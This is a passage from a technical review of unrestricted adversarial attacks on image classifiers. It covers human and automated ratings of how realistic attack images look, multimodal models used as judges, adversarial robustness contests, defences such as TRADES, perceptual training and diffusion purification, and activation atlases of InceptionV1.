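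The results from the four classifiers are evidence that the attacks did more than exploit quirks of the robust ResNet-50. ACA's images, for example, reduced the ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy from 98.9% to 26.6%. Testing visibility directly would require repeating the attacks on that network and collecting new ratings. The group estimates that this would cost about $293 per attack, plus computing time.

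### Other limits of the ratings

SCOOTER tested each attack at one setting, usually the default or the one its developers recommended. The settings of cAdv, for instance, affect both how often it succeeds and how good its images look. An attacker who prioritized natural-looking images could therefore probably get somewhat better ratings.

Participants in SCOOTER were also unusually alert to edits. The study was publicly titled "How good are you at detecting modified images?", and its instructions described signs of editing such as odd colours and sharp edges. Half the images in the main task were attacks, and participants could earn a place on a leaderboard by rating more images correctly. A person checking photographs at work sees far fewer altered ones and may not be looking for edits. SCOOTER measures whether people can find changes when they search for them, and a casual viewer would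 presumably miss more.

The screening shifts the results in the same direction, since it removed people who were bad at finding edits, but the effect seems to have been small. In the cAdv experiment, including seven people who had found the edited image in only four of the six pairs moved the average for altered images from −1.67 to −1.65 and the average for real ones from 0.92 to 0.89.

All participants came from Prolific, an online recruitment service. Their median age was 29, and South Africans were overrepresented. Ratings varied somewhat with age, but no age group's averages contradicted the main result. Participants' screens and lighting also varied. These factors are unlikely to eliminate differences of more than a full point between attacks, but they could change the order of attacks with similar scores.

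### Do automated measures agree with people?

Automated measures are not designed to answer any of the three questions. SSIM and LPIPS compare an image with its original, which a viewer normally never sees, and FID scores a whole collection of images. A small glitch in a face can reveal an edit even when the SSIM and LPIPS scores are good, while a large change of lighting can worsen both scores and still look natural. NIMA needs no original, but Talebi and Milanfar (2017) trained it to predict the scores that people give images for quality and aesthetics, so an attractive photograph can score well even if it has been edited.

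Automated scores and human judgments of realism can differ widely. Yuan and colleagues supported the image quality of Natural Color Fool with NIMA scores similar to those of rival attacks, but SCOOTER's participants found its images the least convincing of all.

Fazlija and colleagues compared their ratings with eight automated measures. One was the Fréchet distance, which uses the same formula as FID but with features from a newer network, DINOv2. They also combined the eight into one score by giving each attack five points for each measure on which it came first, four for second, and so on. The table starts with the attack that people found least convincing. The image counts are estimated from the success rates.

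| Attack | Mean human rating | Successful images | Fréchet distance (lower is better) | Combined score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Color Fool | −1.69 | 2,730 | 147 | 31 |
| cAdv | −1.67 | 910 | 548 | 19 |
| DiffAttack | −1.39 | 1,340 | 696 | 21 |
| ACA | −1.16 | 1,270 | 793 | 11 |
| Hue and saturation shift | −1.06 | 420 | 1,329 | 21 |
| AdvPP | −0.52 | 240 | 1,865 | 17 |

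The Fréchet distance ranked the attacks in exactly the opposite order from the one people gave. The combined score also ranked Natural Color Fool first, by a wide margin.

Part of this reversal may come from the number of images. A Fréchet distance tends to be too high for a small set, because a few hundred images give a poor estimate of the covariance of a long list of features. Except for cAdv, the distances in the table rise steadily as the number of images falls. If each set contained only successful images, as seems likely, Natural Color Fool's low distance partly reflects its high success rate. The kernel distance, another of the eight measures, is designed to avoid this bias. By that measure, the hue and saturation shift came first and AdvPP second, and people preferred the same two in the opposite order. The result is a good reason to distrust FID comparisons between attacks that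 succeed on different numbers of images, but it doesn't quite prove that every comparison of image sets ranks realism in the wrong order.

#### Measures for single images

The group also tested 15 measures that compare each altered image with its original, including SSIM and LPIPS. For each attack, they calculated the rank correlation between each measure and the images' average human ratings. A correlation of 1 would mean that both rank the images in the same order, and 0 would mean no relationship. The number of ratings per image below is calculated from the number of participants and images.

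| Attack | Ratings per image | Best of the 15 measures | Its correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hue and saturation shift | 8.8 | TOPIQ | 0.46 |
| cAdv | 3.4 | PieAPP | 0.17 |
| Natural Color Fool | 1.7 | PSNR | 0.15 |
| DiffAttack | 2.2 | TOPIQ | 0.27 |
| AdvPP | 10.4 | TOPIQ | 0.10 |
| ACA | 2.3 | TOPIQ | 0.14 |

Neither LPIPS nor SSIM came first for any attack, and SSIM was the worst of the 15 measures for the hue and saturation shift, with a correlation of 0.07. TOPIQ, a neural network that scores image quality, did best overall but had a slightly negative correlation for cAdv.

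These figures are weaker evidence against the measures for Natural Color Fool, DiffAttack and ACA, whose images had only one or two ratings each. An average of so few ratings is too noisy for any measure to match closely. AdvPP's images had about ten ratings each, and the best measure still reached only 0.10. LPIPS and SSIM can show how far an attack has moved an image from its original, but they are poor evidence that people will accept the result as untouched.

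### Multimodal models as judges

A model that reads images and text can answer the same question as a human participant. Fazlija and colleagues had OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o rate each image separately, using written instructions based on those for people. They estimate that this costs at most about $4.90 per attack, compared with $293 for a human study. The last column below gives the share of images that GPT-4o rated on the correct side of zero.

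| Images | Mean rating, people | Mean rating, GPT-4o | GPT-4o correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 0.87 | 1.81 | 95.8% |
| Hue and saturation shift | −1.06 | −0.91 | 89.1% |
| cAdv | −1.67 | −1.41 | 90.2% |
| Natural Color Fool | −1.69 | −1.50 | 94.7% |
| DiffAttack | −1.39 | −1.51 | 88.7% |
| AdvPP | −0.52 | 0.50 | 29.5% |
| ACA | −1.16 | −0.63 | 61.4% |

GPT-4o agreed with people about the obvious attacks but missed most of AdvPP's edits, and on average it rated those images on the "real" side. A poor rating from GPT-4o can therefore help reject an attack with little effort, but a good rating is much weaker evidence of realism, because GPT-4o did worst on the images that people also found hardest.

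Newer models do better on a related task, spotting images that are wholly AI-generated. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), 19 recent models classified 198 portraits after being given four labelled examples. The best models were more accurate than people, but the models' confidence poorly predicted whether they were right. The visual clues they cited matched their verdicts more closely than they matched whether the portrait was really AI-generated. *Beyond Generation* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 classified 78.8% of single face images correctly. Gemini 2.5's accuracy dropped below 50% when it was given a real photograph next to the generated one, although the comparison should have made the task easier.

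Two other studies used such models to grade synthetic or edited pictures. In *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026), Gemini accepted 99.4% of real images and 43.8% of artificially edited ones, but the study had no human ratings for comparison. *ImagenWorld* (2026) compared its model judge with human raters. The judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another on broad criteria, such as whether a picture matched its prompt. It was too lenient on visible flaws such as unreadable text and glitches at the edges of objects, which resemble the traces that DiffAttack and AdvPP leave.

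None of these four studies tested the newer models on unrestricted adversarial examples, so the models' accuracy on generated faces may not carry over to them. Attackers have nevertheless begun to rely on such models to assess realism. Song, Go and Jung checked the naturalness of their text-guided edits with a multimodal model, FID and five automated quality scores, but not with people.

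## Contests and experiments with defences

Researchers who test their own defence also choose the attacks, so a good result may only mean that they prepared for those attacks. In a contest, other people choose the attacks. Researchers have organised two contests for unrestricted adversarial examples, but the 2018 contest seems never to have got past its warm-up, and the 2021 contest ranked attacks rather than defences. Most of the evidence about defences therefore comes from papers that propose a new defence or a new attack.

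### Bird or bicycle?

In *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, Brown and Olsson (2018) announced the contest that Brown and colleagues had proposed. Its goal was a classifier that makes no confident errors. To make the task as easy as they could, the organisers asked classifiers only to decide whether a picture shows a bird or a bicycle. People hardly ever confuse the two, so nobody could blame an error on the difficulty of the question.

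The pictures came from OpenImages, a public collection of photographs. At least three people had to be certain that a picture contained a bird and no bicycle, or a bicycle and no bird. The bird or bicycle also had to be real, complete and unobstructed, and fill at least half of the picture. The same rules applied to attackers' images, which could include new photographs and 3D renderings.

Brown and colleagues set these conditions for defenders:

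- The model answers "bird" or "bicycle" or abstains, and it may abstain on every attack image.
- On a private set of clean pictures, it must answer at least 80% and get all of those answers right.
- It must withstand every attack image that anyone has already submitted.
- Its code and weights are public, so attackers have white-box access.
- A single confident error breaks the defence.

Without the 80% rule, a model that always abstained would win. Half of the prize pool was for the first defence to survive 90 days after someone staked it by offering a small reward for breaking it. The other half was for attackers. The organisers planned to publish new attack images every week, and defenders could appeal if they thought an image was ambiguous. The contest's standard is much stricter than Goldwasser and colleagues' guarantees with abstention, which allow a limited share of errors.

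### The warm-up

Before offering prizes, the organisers wanted to know whether anyone could solve the task against fixed attacks. They chose three and ran them against each submitted model:

- SPSA estimates the gradient from queries and stays within an ℓ∞ limit (1,000 images).
- The Boundary attack uses only the model's final answers and looks for a small ℓ2 change (100 images).
- A grid search tries rotations and shifts, as Engstrom and colleagues did (1,000 images).

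The table shows accuracy at 80% coverage, which means a classifier can abstain on a fifth of the images. It also includes a test with ordinary image corruptions.

| Entry | Date | Corruptions | Rotations and shifts | SPSA | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet trained on ImageNet | September 2018 | 99.2% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| ResNet trained on birds and bicycles | October 2018 | 74.6% | 49.5% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
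| TRADESv2 | January 2019 | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| LLR_ADV_TRAIN | December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted the entry with the perfect score. Uesato was also one of the researchers behind the SPSA attack. The organisers said they were verifying the entry and preparing to launch the full contest. Almost seven years later, the contest's published status is unchanged, with no staked defence or prize winner, so the full contest seems never to have opened.

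A perfect score in the warm-up falls far short of the original goal. Brown and colleagues expected some entries to beat the fixed attacks without being robust, and they wrote a trivial one to show this. It adds a little random noise to each picture and returns only 0 or 1 for each class instead of a probability. The noise shifts the decision boundary that the Boundary attack follows, and the 0 or 1 output hides the small changes in probability from which SPSA estimates a gradient. This stops both attacks completely, although the classifier is no better at recognising birds. It does not help against the grid search, which tries every combination.

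The name of the 2019 entry suggests adversarial training, and nothing indicates that it relied on such tricks. However, all three warm-up attacks start from an existing photograph and either change its pixels slightly or move it, so the warm-up did not include recoloured birds, generated birds or new photographs that an attacker had picked for being difficult. The sample was also small for a contest in which a model loses after one error. A model that makes no errors on 100 Boundary images could still fail on about 3% of such images.

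### The 2021 contest on ImageNet

*Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest linked to the computer vision conference CVPR, in which contestants attacked classifiers but did not build defences. The organisers supplied 15,000 ImageNet photographs that the target models labelled correctly, 5,000 for each of three stages. Contestants altered the photographs without access to the target models, which padded and blurred each image before classifying it. The organisers switched to larger target models for the second stage.

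A program scored the first two stages. With A for the attack success rate and L for the average LPIPS, clipped to lie between 0.2 and 0.7, the score was

$$S=100\times A\times\sqrt{1-\frac{\min(\mathrm{FID},200)}{200}}\times\sqrt{1-2(L-0.2)}.$$

An attack that fooled the targets 80% of the time, with an FID of 50 and an LPIPS of 0.3, would score 100 × 0.8 × 0.87 × 0.89, or about 62. The LPIPS term was meant to stop contestants from submitting different pictures found online. The contest therefore required images to stay close to an original, which the bird-or-bicycle contest did not.

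In the final stage, five annotators compared each successful image with its original and voted on whether its meaning had changed. If they decided it had, the image scored zero. Five annotators also rated the image's quality on a five-point scale, and its score was otherwise the average rating divided by 5. The maximum total was 5,000. The winning team, AdvRandom, scored 2,210, and GoodAdv came second with 2,114.

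AdvRandom's images had an average rating of 2.85, counting those with a changed meaning as zero. The middle of the scale meant "so so" quality, so even the winning images were often visibly damaged. The total and the average rating imply that AdvRandom fooled the final targets about 78% of the time.

GoodAdv probably came second because it fooled the targets more often, although Chen, Mao and colleagues attribute its place to the good visual quality of its images. AdvRandom's report gives the runner-up's average rating as 2.3. If GoodAdv's average was no higher than that, it needed a success rate of at least 92% to reach 2,114 points.

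### How the geometry-aware attack won

AdvRandom won the unrestricted contest with an attack that has an ℓ∞ limit, although the limit varies from image to image. Liu, Zhang and Zhang (2022) describe this "geometry-aware" method in *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes*. Some photographs lie closer to a classifier's decision boundary than others, so a fixed limit large enough for the most difficult photograph would damage all the others unnecessarily.

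The attacker cannot see the target, so other models have to indicate when a change is large enough:

1. Divide the available models into a training group and a validation group.
2. Attack the training group with the smallest limit, using signed gradient steps as PGD does.
3. Stop if the validation group's confidence in the true class has fallen below a threshold.
4. Otherwise raise the limit and continue from the current image.

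In the contest, the training and validation groups each had eight networks, and the threshold was 1%. The limits on changes to a pixel value ran from 4/255 to 64/255, about a quarter of the full scale. The two groups need to differ because, if they are too similar, an image that fools the training group will also fool the validation group, and the search will stop before the image can fool an unfamiliar target.

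In a separate experiment, the underlying attack fooled Inception-ResNet-v2 63.9% of the time with a fixed limit and 69.4% with an adaptive one, which also made smaller changes on average. Liu and colleagues chose the threshold by checking success on the target model, so these rates somewhat overstate what an attacker without access to it could achieve. The contest was a fairer test in that respect, but its listed target models were not adversarially trained. In the SCOOTER study, a geometry-aware attack rarely fooled the robust ResNet-50.

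The same search also works with other kinds of change. In one version, a network encodes the photograph as features, the attack rescales the average and spread of each feature channel, and a decoder turns the result back into an image. This mainly alters colour and texture. The table compares this style attack with the pixel attack, both carried out without access to the models. The PGD column shows an attack with full access.

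| Model | No attack | White-box PGD, 4/255 | Transferred pixel attack | Transferred style attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with a fast form of adversarial training | 77.3% | 40.6% | 74.0% | 35.1% |
| Adversarially trained ResNeXt-101 with feature denoising | 80.3% | 52.2% | 78.7% | 47.8% |
| Network trained on heavily edited images | 96.1% | 0.0% | 58.9% | 63.2% |
| EfficientNet-L2, a very large classifier | 99.5% | 0.0% | 81.3% | 86.0% |

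The style attack lowered the accuracy of the two adversarially trained networks more than PGD did, even though PGD had full access to their weights. EfficientNet-L2 withstood the style attack best, but PGD reduced its accuracy to zero. High accuracy on images made for other models is therefore poor evidence that a classifier would resist an attacker with access to its weights.

### What each defence assumes

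Every defence relies on some assumption about the attacker:

| Defence | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Norm-bounded adversarial training | The attack stays within a fixed pixel distance of a photograph |
| Perceptual adversarial training | The attack stays within a fixed distance measured by a neural network |
| Training on generated attacks | Future attacks resemble the images that the generator produces |
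| Diffusion purification | Added noise hides the attacker's change, and denoising does not bring it back |
| Joint training on several attacks | The attack belongs to a type that the developers included |

An informed attacker can look for images that violate a defence's assumption, or for weaknesses in the defence where the assumption holds, so a good test should try both.

### Norm-bounded training and unseen attacks

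TRADESv2, the runner-up in the bird-or-bicycle warm-up, takes its name from a method in Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They divide a classifier's error under attack into two parts:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}}=\mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}}+\mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}.$$

The natural error, R_nat, is the share of clean images the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error, R_bdy, is the share of clean images it gets right that are within ε of a point where its answer changes. TRADES minimises a normal loss on clean images plus a penalty for any difference between the classifier's outputs on an image and an attacked copy. The penalty's weight determines how much clean accuracy the developer gives up for robustness.

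A toy example shows why accuracy and robustness may conflict. Suppose two classes alternate along a line in stripes of width ε. A perfect classifier has no natural error, but every point is within ε of the other class, so its error under attack is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer is useless, but its error is 50% with or without an attack, so it has the lower robust error.

TRADES reached about 57% accuracy under white-box norm-bounded attack, compared with at most about 47% for a set of earlier defences. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced a benchmark, ImageNet-UA, to measure how well robustness to norm-bounded attacks carries over to other attacks. It has six attacks that developers are asked not to train on: an ℓ1 attack, smooth warping, changes to the coefficients that JPEG files use to store a picture, and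 artificial fog, snow and striped noise. Each attack optimises its changes against the network being tested.

For each attack, the benchmark adds up the network's accuracy at six strengths and divides the total by the accuracy that adversarial training against that attack achieves. A score of 100 means the network does as well as if its developers had known the attack in advance. The last column below averages the six scores.

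| Training | Clean accuracy | Score against ℓ∞ attack | Score against six unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞ limit of 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞ limit of 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| Best ℓ2 limit | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Norm-bounded training clearly helps against these attacks, a more encouraging result than those of the rotation and colour experiments. But even the best network scored only about half as high as networks trained on each attack would have. Raising the ℓ∞ limit from 4/255 to 16/255 improved the score against ℓ∞ attacks but lowered it against unseen ones, which is further evidence against enlarging the pixel limit as a way to reach general robustness.

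Kang and colleagues' benchmark is meant to test defences against unforeseen attacks, but its code is public, so it relies on developers not to train on those attacks. An open contest would keep producing new ones.

### Perceptual adversarial training

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tried to cover many kinds of small change at once by replacing the pixel limit with a limit on LPIPS. The difficulty is that the set of images within a given LPIPS distance has a complicated shape, so an attack cannot return to it by simply clipping each pixel. One of their attacks, the Lagrangian perceptual attack (LPA), uses a penalty instead:

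$$\max_{\tilde x}\; \mathcal{L}(f(\tilde x),y)-\lambda\max\left(0,\,d(\tilde x,x)-\epsilon\right).$$

Here d is the LPIPS distance between the altered image x̃ and the original x, and the loss is high when the classifier f gives a wrong class a higher score than the correct one. The penalty is zero inside the limit and grows steadily outside it. The attack adjusts λ until it finds a misclassified image within the limit. Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) uses a faster version of LPA to make its training images.

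The group tested PAT on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, with five attacks that were not used in its training: ℓ∞, ℓ2, JPEG, warping and recolouring. An image counted as correct only if the network withstood all five, which is a much harder test than an average over attacks. Accuracy was 32.5% with PAT, 12.3% with ℓ2 training and 0.5% with ℓ∞ training. This is good evidence that training with a broader distance makes a network robust to a wider range of attacks.

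PAT covers only part of the problem, because it aims to resist changes that people do not notice. Laidlaw and colleagues distinguish this aim from resisting unrestricted adversarial examples. A bright green dog, a newly generated digit or an unusual photograph of a bird would normally fall outside the LPIPS limit. PAT is also weak against attackers who also use LPIPS. One such attack, LPA, reduced even the most robust classifier in the study to 2.4% accuracy on ImageNet-100, with changes the researchers considered imperceptible.

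### Training on AdvDiffuser's images

Chen, Gao and colleagues trained three CIFAR-10 classifiers on images from AdvDiffuser, their diffusion attack that protects the regions a class activation map highlights. They used altered photographs for one classifier, images made from scratch for another, and both kinds for the third. The table compares the accuracy of these three classifiers with that of a network trained under an ℓ2 limit. ReColorAdv is a recolouring attack, and stAdv is the smooth warp of Xiao and colleagues.

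| Attack | ℓ2 training | Altered photographs | Images from scratch | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.2% | 81.8% | 61.2% | 67.0% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 33.4% | 8.0% | 22.8% | 12.3% |
| JPEG | 6.4% | 3.0% | 17.6% | 8.6% |
| ReColorAdv | 38.0% | 39.0% | 34.4% | 35.0% |
| LPA | 0.0% | 35.6% | 30.2% | 30.6% |
| stAdv | 0.4% | 1.5% | 6.8% | 2.4% |

Accuracy rose most against LPA, from zero to between 30% and 36%. Training on images made from scratch also helped against JPEG changes. It brought essentially no gain against recolouring, since the norm-trained network was already at 38.0%. All four networks failed almost completely against warping. The paper says its networks gained some robustness against every attack, which is technically true but generous for an accuracy of 1.5%.

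Ordinary training gave 94.7% accuracy on clean images, and training on images generated from scratch reduced this by more than 33 percentage points. Wrong labels may have contributed to the drop, since some generated images may not show the class that the diffusion model was meant to produce.

The table does not include AdvDiffuser, so it does not show whether the trained networks could withstand a new round of the same attack. Dunn and colleagues' experiment with GANs suggests they might not, because a retrained generator could still fool a classifier trained on the generator's earlier images.

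### A colour attack against eleven defences

Yuan and colleagues tested Natural Color Fool, an attack that recolours images, on eleven defended models. Some of the defences clean the image before classification, and the others use adversarial training. The group made the images using an undefended Inception-v3 as the substitute model and did not adapt them to any defence. On average, the defended models misclassified 48.1% of the images.

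They also got about 16% of the unaltered photographs wrong. The last column below subtracts these errors for several defences and an undefended VGG-19.

| Model | Errors, unaltered | Errors, recoloured | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, no defence | 11.4% | 57.7% | 46.3 points |
| VGG-19, JPEG compression | 17.4% | 62.6% | 45.2 points |
| VGG-19, NRP (a learned image cleaner) | 16.8% | 66.2% | 49.4 points |
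| VGG-19, conversion to greyscale | 26.7% | 37.9% | 11.2 points |
| Adversarially trained ResNeXt with feature denoising | 19.8% | 60.1% | 40.3 points |
| Adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2 | 4.2% | 26.9% | 22.7 points |

Yuan and colleagues observe that several cleaning methods made the attack more successful. Most of that increase disappears after subtracting the errors that cleaning causes on ordinary photographs. JPEG compression, for example, increases those errors about as much as it increases the attack's success rate. The cleaning methods mainly failed to help, which makes sense because their designers expected fine noise and the attack changes colour across large areas.

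Converting images to greyscale removed about three quarters of the attack's effect, because it discards the colour information that the attack alters. But it also more than doubled the error rate on unaltered photographs, and an attacker who knew about the conversion could change lightness or shape instead.

### Diffusion purification

DiffPure (2022), a widely studied form of diffusion purification, cleans images before classification by adding random noise and then removing it with a diffusion model. The noise should drown out a small adversarial change, and the diffusion model should restore a normal picture. The classifier needs no retraining.

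Testing this defence against an informed attacker was difficult because computing a gradient through dozens of denoising steps takes a lot of memory. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) explains that most developers of such defences had therefore relied on an attack called BPDA, which runs the real defence forwards but substitutes a simpler function when computing the gradient. DiffPure's developers went further and used the adjoint method, which estimates the gradient of the whole process without storing every step.

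The adjoint method made the attack too weak. *DiffAttack* (2023), unrelated to the image-editing attack of the same name in earlier sections, introduced a stronger attack. It divides the gradient calculation into segments to save memory and adds a loss at intermediate steps that pushes the reconstruction off course. It lowered accuracy by over 20 percentage points more than the best previous attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and by over 10 points more on ImageNet at 4/255. *ADBM* (2024) found that tests of DiffPure were still insufficient even after others replaced the adjoint method. Because the defence is random, an attack needs enough steps and enough random samples to find a reliable direction.

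These results are for norm-bounded attacks, which purification should handle best. Noise strong enough to hide a change of 8/255 may not hide a blue tint over the whole picture. An image from a diffusion attack may be even harder to clean, because another diffusion model has already made it look plausible.

### Training on several attacks at once

A developer can also train on many attacks together, but gains against one often come with losses against another. Xie, He and Fang (2026), in *TaFD*, offer a geometric explanation for colour changes and norm-bounded changes. To separate the classes, the gradient of the loss must have a component of at least some size C along a useful direction u. With ordinary straight-line distance, the shortest such gradient has length C/‖u‖. Making the classifier insensitive to colour requires a gradient at right angles to every direction of colour change, and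 the shortest one then has length

$$\frac{C}{\|u\|\sin\theta},$$

where θ is the angle between u and the space of colour changes. If θ is 30°, the minimum length doubles. A longer gradient makes the classifier more sensitive to small pixel changes. The argument applies only to very small changes, but it suggests why a single network struggles to resist both.

TaFD is designed to avoid the conflict by treating types of attack separately. Norm-bounded attacks mostly add fine detail, while colour attacks make smooth changes over large areas, so the method sorts known attacks into six groups by the pattern of their changes. A small classifier predicts which group an input belongs to, and the main network processes the input with filters specific to that group. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs. ACE is a colour attack, and the average covers two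 norm-bounded and five colour attacks.

| Defence | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ACE | Average of seven attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAMP | 25.5% | 2.9% | 13.3% |
| MNG | 4.7% | 30.3% | 22.6% |
| Mean-AT (average loss over all attacks) | 7.3% | 30.3% | 25.6% |
| TaFD | 13.6% | 37.4% | 31.9% |

TaFD is more balanced than the other defences here. Over six combinations of dataset and network, its average accuracy was 5.9 points above the best rival's, although it came second in one. The paper's abstract reports a gain of about 11 points, which is the best of the six results. An attacker would choose the most effective attack rather than an average one, and against that attack TaFD's accuracy on CIFAR-100 is at most 13.6%.

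Xie and colleagues also report results with stAdv warps and an attack on latent codes. TaFD labelled 41.1% of warped CIFAR-10 images correctly, far more than the networks trained on AdvDiffuser's images did. But TaFD's training included those warps, so the experiment shows that the method can accommodate more types of attack but does not show that it resists types left out of its training.

The researchers designed an attack for an attacker who knows how TaFD works. It is meant to make the small classifier output the wrong group and the main network output the wrong label. For some attacks, including the ℓ∞ one, the small classifier was almost always wrong, yet the main network's accuracy did not fall. The researchers suggest that the two goals conflict, so pursuing both weakens the attack on the label.

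That result rules out only one strategy, because an informed attacker does not need to mislead the small classifier if doing so weakens the attack. The choice between filter groups also has no usable gradient, so all the attacks on TaFD relied on BPDA's approximation, as many early tests of purification did. A more direct test would fix each of the six groups in turn, attack the main network with exact gradients, and keep only the misclassified images that TaFD itself assigns to that group.

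## Activation atlases and the attacks they suggest

In nearly all the attacks so far, a program finds the adversarial image by following gradients or trying many settings, and the people running it may not know why the result works. An attacker can also study the network first, guess what it has learned, and build an image by hand to exploit that. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues at Google and OpenAI did this in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), using an activation atlas, a two-dimensional map of what one layer of a network responds to. They studied InceptionV1, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes and won the classification task in the 2014 ImageNet contest.

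An atlas shows what kinds of things the layer responds to across a large collection of photographs, and which classes those things support. Unlike a Grad-CAM map, it does not show location.

### From a million photographs to one map

Carter and colleagues compare studying a layer one neuron at a time to learning English from its 26 letters, when seeing how letters commonly combine into words would explain much more. Gilboa and Gur-Ari (2019) found some support for this view in *Wider Networks Learn Better Features*. They trained two networks on MNIST digits, one with 20 neurons in its second-to-last layer and one with 2,048, and both reached 99.0% accuracy. Images synthesised to excite single neurons looked somewhat like digits for the narrow network but not for the wide one. An atlas of the wide network still showed clear digits, and even separated 4s with a closed top from other 4s, and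 7s with a crossbar from other 7s.

To make an atlas of one layer, Carter and colleagues follow these steps:

1. Run a million randomly chosen ImageNet training photographs through the network and record one activation vector from each, at a random position away from the edges.
2. Use UMAP or t-SNE to give each vector a place on a flat page. Both methods try to keep similar vectors close together.
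3. Lay a grid over the page and average the vectors in each cell.
4. Synthesise an image for each average and put it in the cell.

Step 3 averages the full vectors, so the flat layout affects only which vectors are averaged together. Each synthesised image, or icon, produces roughly the average activations of its cell when given to the network.

### Drawing an icon

To draw an icon, a program changes an image's pixels by gradient steps, as an attack does. Let v be the average vector of a cell and h the vector that the current image produces. The usual method maximises the dot product h·v, but Carter and colleagues preferred

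$$\frac{(h\cdot v)^{n+1}}{(\|h\|\,\|v\|)^{n}}.$$

This is the dot product multiplied n times by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so it gives more weight to direction. Suppose a layer has two neurons and v = (1, 0), so only the first neuron should fire. One candidate image produces h = (4, 4) and another produces h = (3, 0).

| Objective | h = (4, 4) | h = (3, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain dot product | 4 | 3 |
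| n = 1 | 16/5.66 ≈ 2.83 | 9/3 = 3 |
| n = 4 | 1 | 3 |

The dot product is higher for (4, 4), although that image excites the second neuron just as strongly as the first. An icon made this way could show a feature that has nothing to do with the cell. With n = 1 the objective is already higher for (3, 0), and with n = 4 it is much higher.

When n is odd, the formula gives h = (−3, 0) the same score as its opposite, (3, 0). Gilboa and Gur-Ari used n = 4 and kept the cosine factor at 0.1 or above. This lower limit also gives the program a gradient to follow when an early image points in nearly the wrong direction.

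At each step, they also shifted, resized or rotated the image slightly, so that the result would not depend on an exact arrangement of pixels. Otherwise, the program might produce something like the noise of a norm-bounded attack, which has the right effect on the network but looks meaningless to a viewer. Carter and colleagues found that whitening, which rescales the activations so that no direction is stretched, could also improve the icons, though they say they don't fully understand why.

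### Which classes an activation supports

An icon shows what a group of activations looks like but not how it affects the classifier's answer. For that, the group used a method from Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. The attribution of an activation vector h to class c is

$$h\cdot\nabla_h\,\mathrm{logit}_c=\sum_i h_i\,\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{logit}_c}{\partial h_i}.$$

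The attribution for a class is the sum of each neuron's output times its gradient, which is the rate at which the class score rises with that output. Suppose three neurons have outputs 3, 1 and 0, and their gradients for "scuba diver" are 0.2, −0.1 and 0.9. The attribution is 0.6 − 0.1 + 0 = 0.5. The third neuron has the largest gradient but contributes nothing because its output is 0. Grad-CAM does much the same calculation but first averages the gradient over all positions.

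Repeating this for all 1,000 classes gives each vector a list of 1,000 attributions. The atlas averages these lists within each cell and labels the cell's icon with the class that has the highest average.

In mixed5b, the layer just before the class scores, the attributions are straightforward because the scores depend linearly on the activations. In earlier layers they are approximate and can mislead. Suppose a later neuron outputs ReLU(a + b − 1.5), where a measures windows and b measures water, so that it fires only when both are present. If a and b are both 1, it outputs 0.5. Both gradients are 1, so the method credits windows and water with 1 each, for a total of four times the output. If b is 0 while a is still 1, the neuron outputs 0 and windows get no credit.

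Olah and colleagues acknowledged that many attribution methods seemed unreliable, partly because of such interactions. In their experience, attributions from high-level features to class scores were more consistent than attributions to pixels. Averaging attributions over a cell also helps, because it shows which classes a feature tends to support across many contexts. In early layers, however, the averages are tiny and the top classes are fairly arbitrary, because it is hard to tell what a picture shows from a texture without context.

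### What the layers of InceptionV1 respond to

The atlas of mixed4c, a layer about halfway through the network, has recognisable regions. Animal heads lie at the top left, with fur and the backs of four-legged animals below them, then legs and feet, then bare ground, and then beaches and open water. The other side has regions for text, people and fruit.

The labels show how much the network uses context. Icons of water support "starfish", "stingray" and "hippopotamus" even when they show no animal. Few ImageNet classes are kinds of people, so icons of people mostly support things people wear or use, such as "bow tie" and "hammer". A classifier that relies heavily on water could mistake one sea animal for another. *ATLAS-AL* (2026), an automated search unrelated to activation atlases, found generated pictures of stingrays that a classifier mistook for great white sharks, which the paper attributes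 to the ocean background.

Later layers combine simpler features. In mixed4c, sand and water are separate icons that both support "sandbar", while in mixed5b a single icon contains both. In mixed4d, the layer after mixed4c, the main evidence for "fireboat" is windows, cranes and water. The windows support "streetcar" even more strongly than "fireboat", so the network must use other features to distinguish them, such as buildings for the streetcar and water for the boat. Sharing a feature between classes is therefore normal and often harmless.

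### Atlases for one class or two

A full atlas has too many icons to show easily how the network recognises one class. A *class activation atlas* keeps only the vectors that support a chosen class and arranges them in a new layout. The group used t-SNE for these smaller sets because it generally gave better results than UMAP. Carter (2019) gives several examples in a Google blog post. The atlas for "red fox" has pointed ears and white snouts, but also woods and snow. The one for "ibex", a wild goat, has horns and brown fur, but also rocky hillsides.

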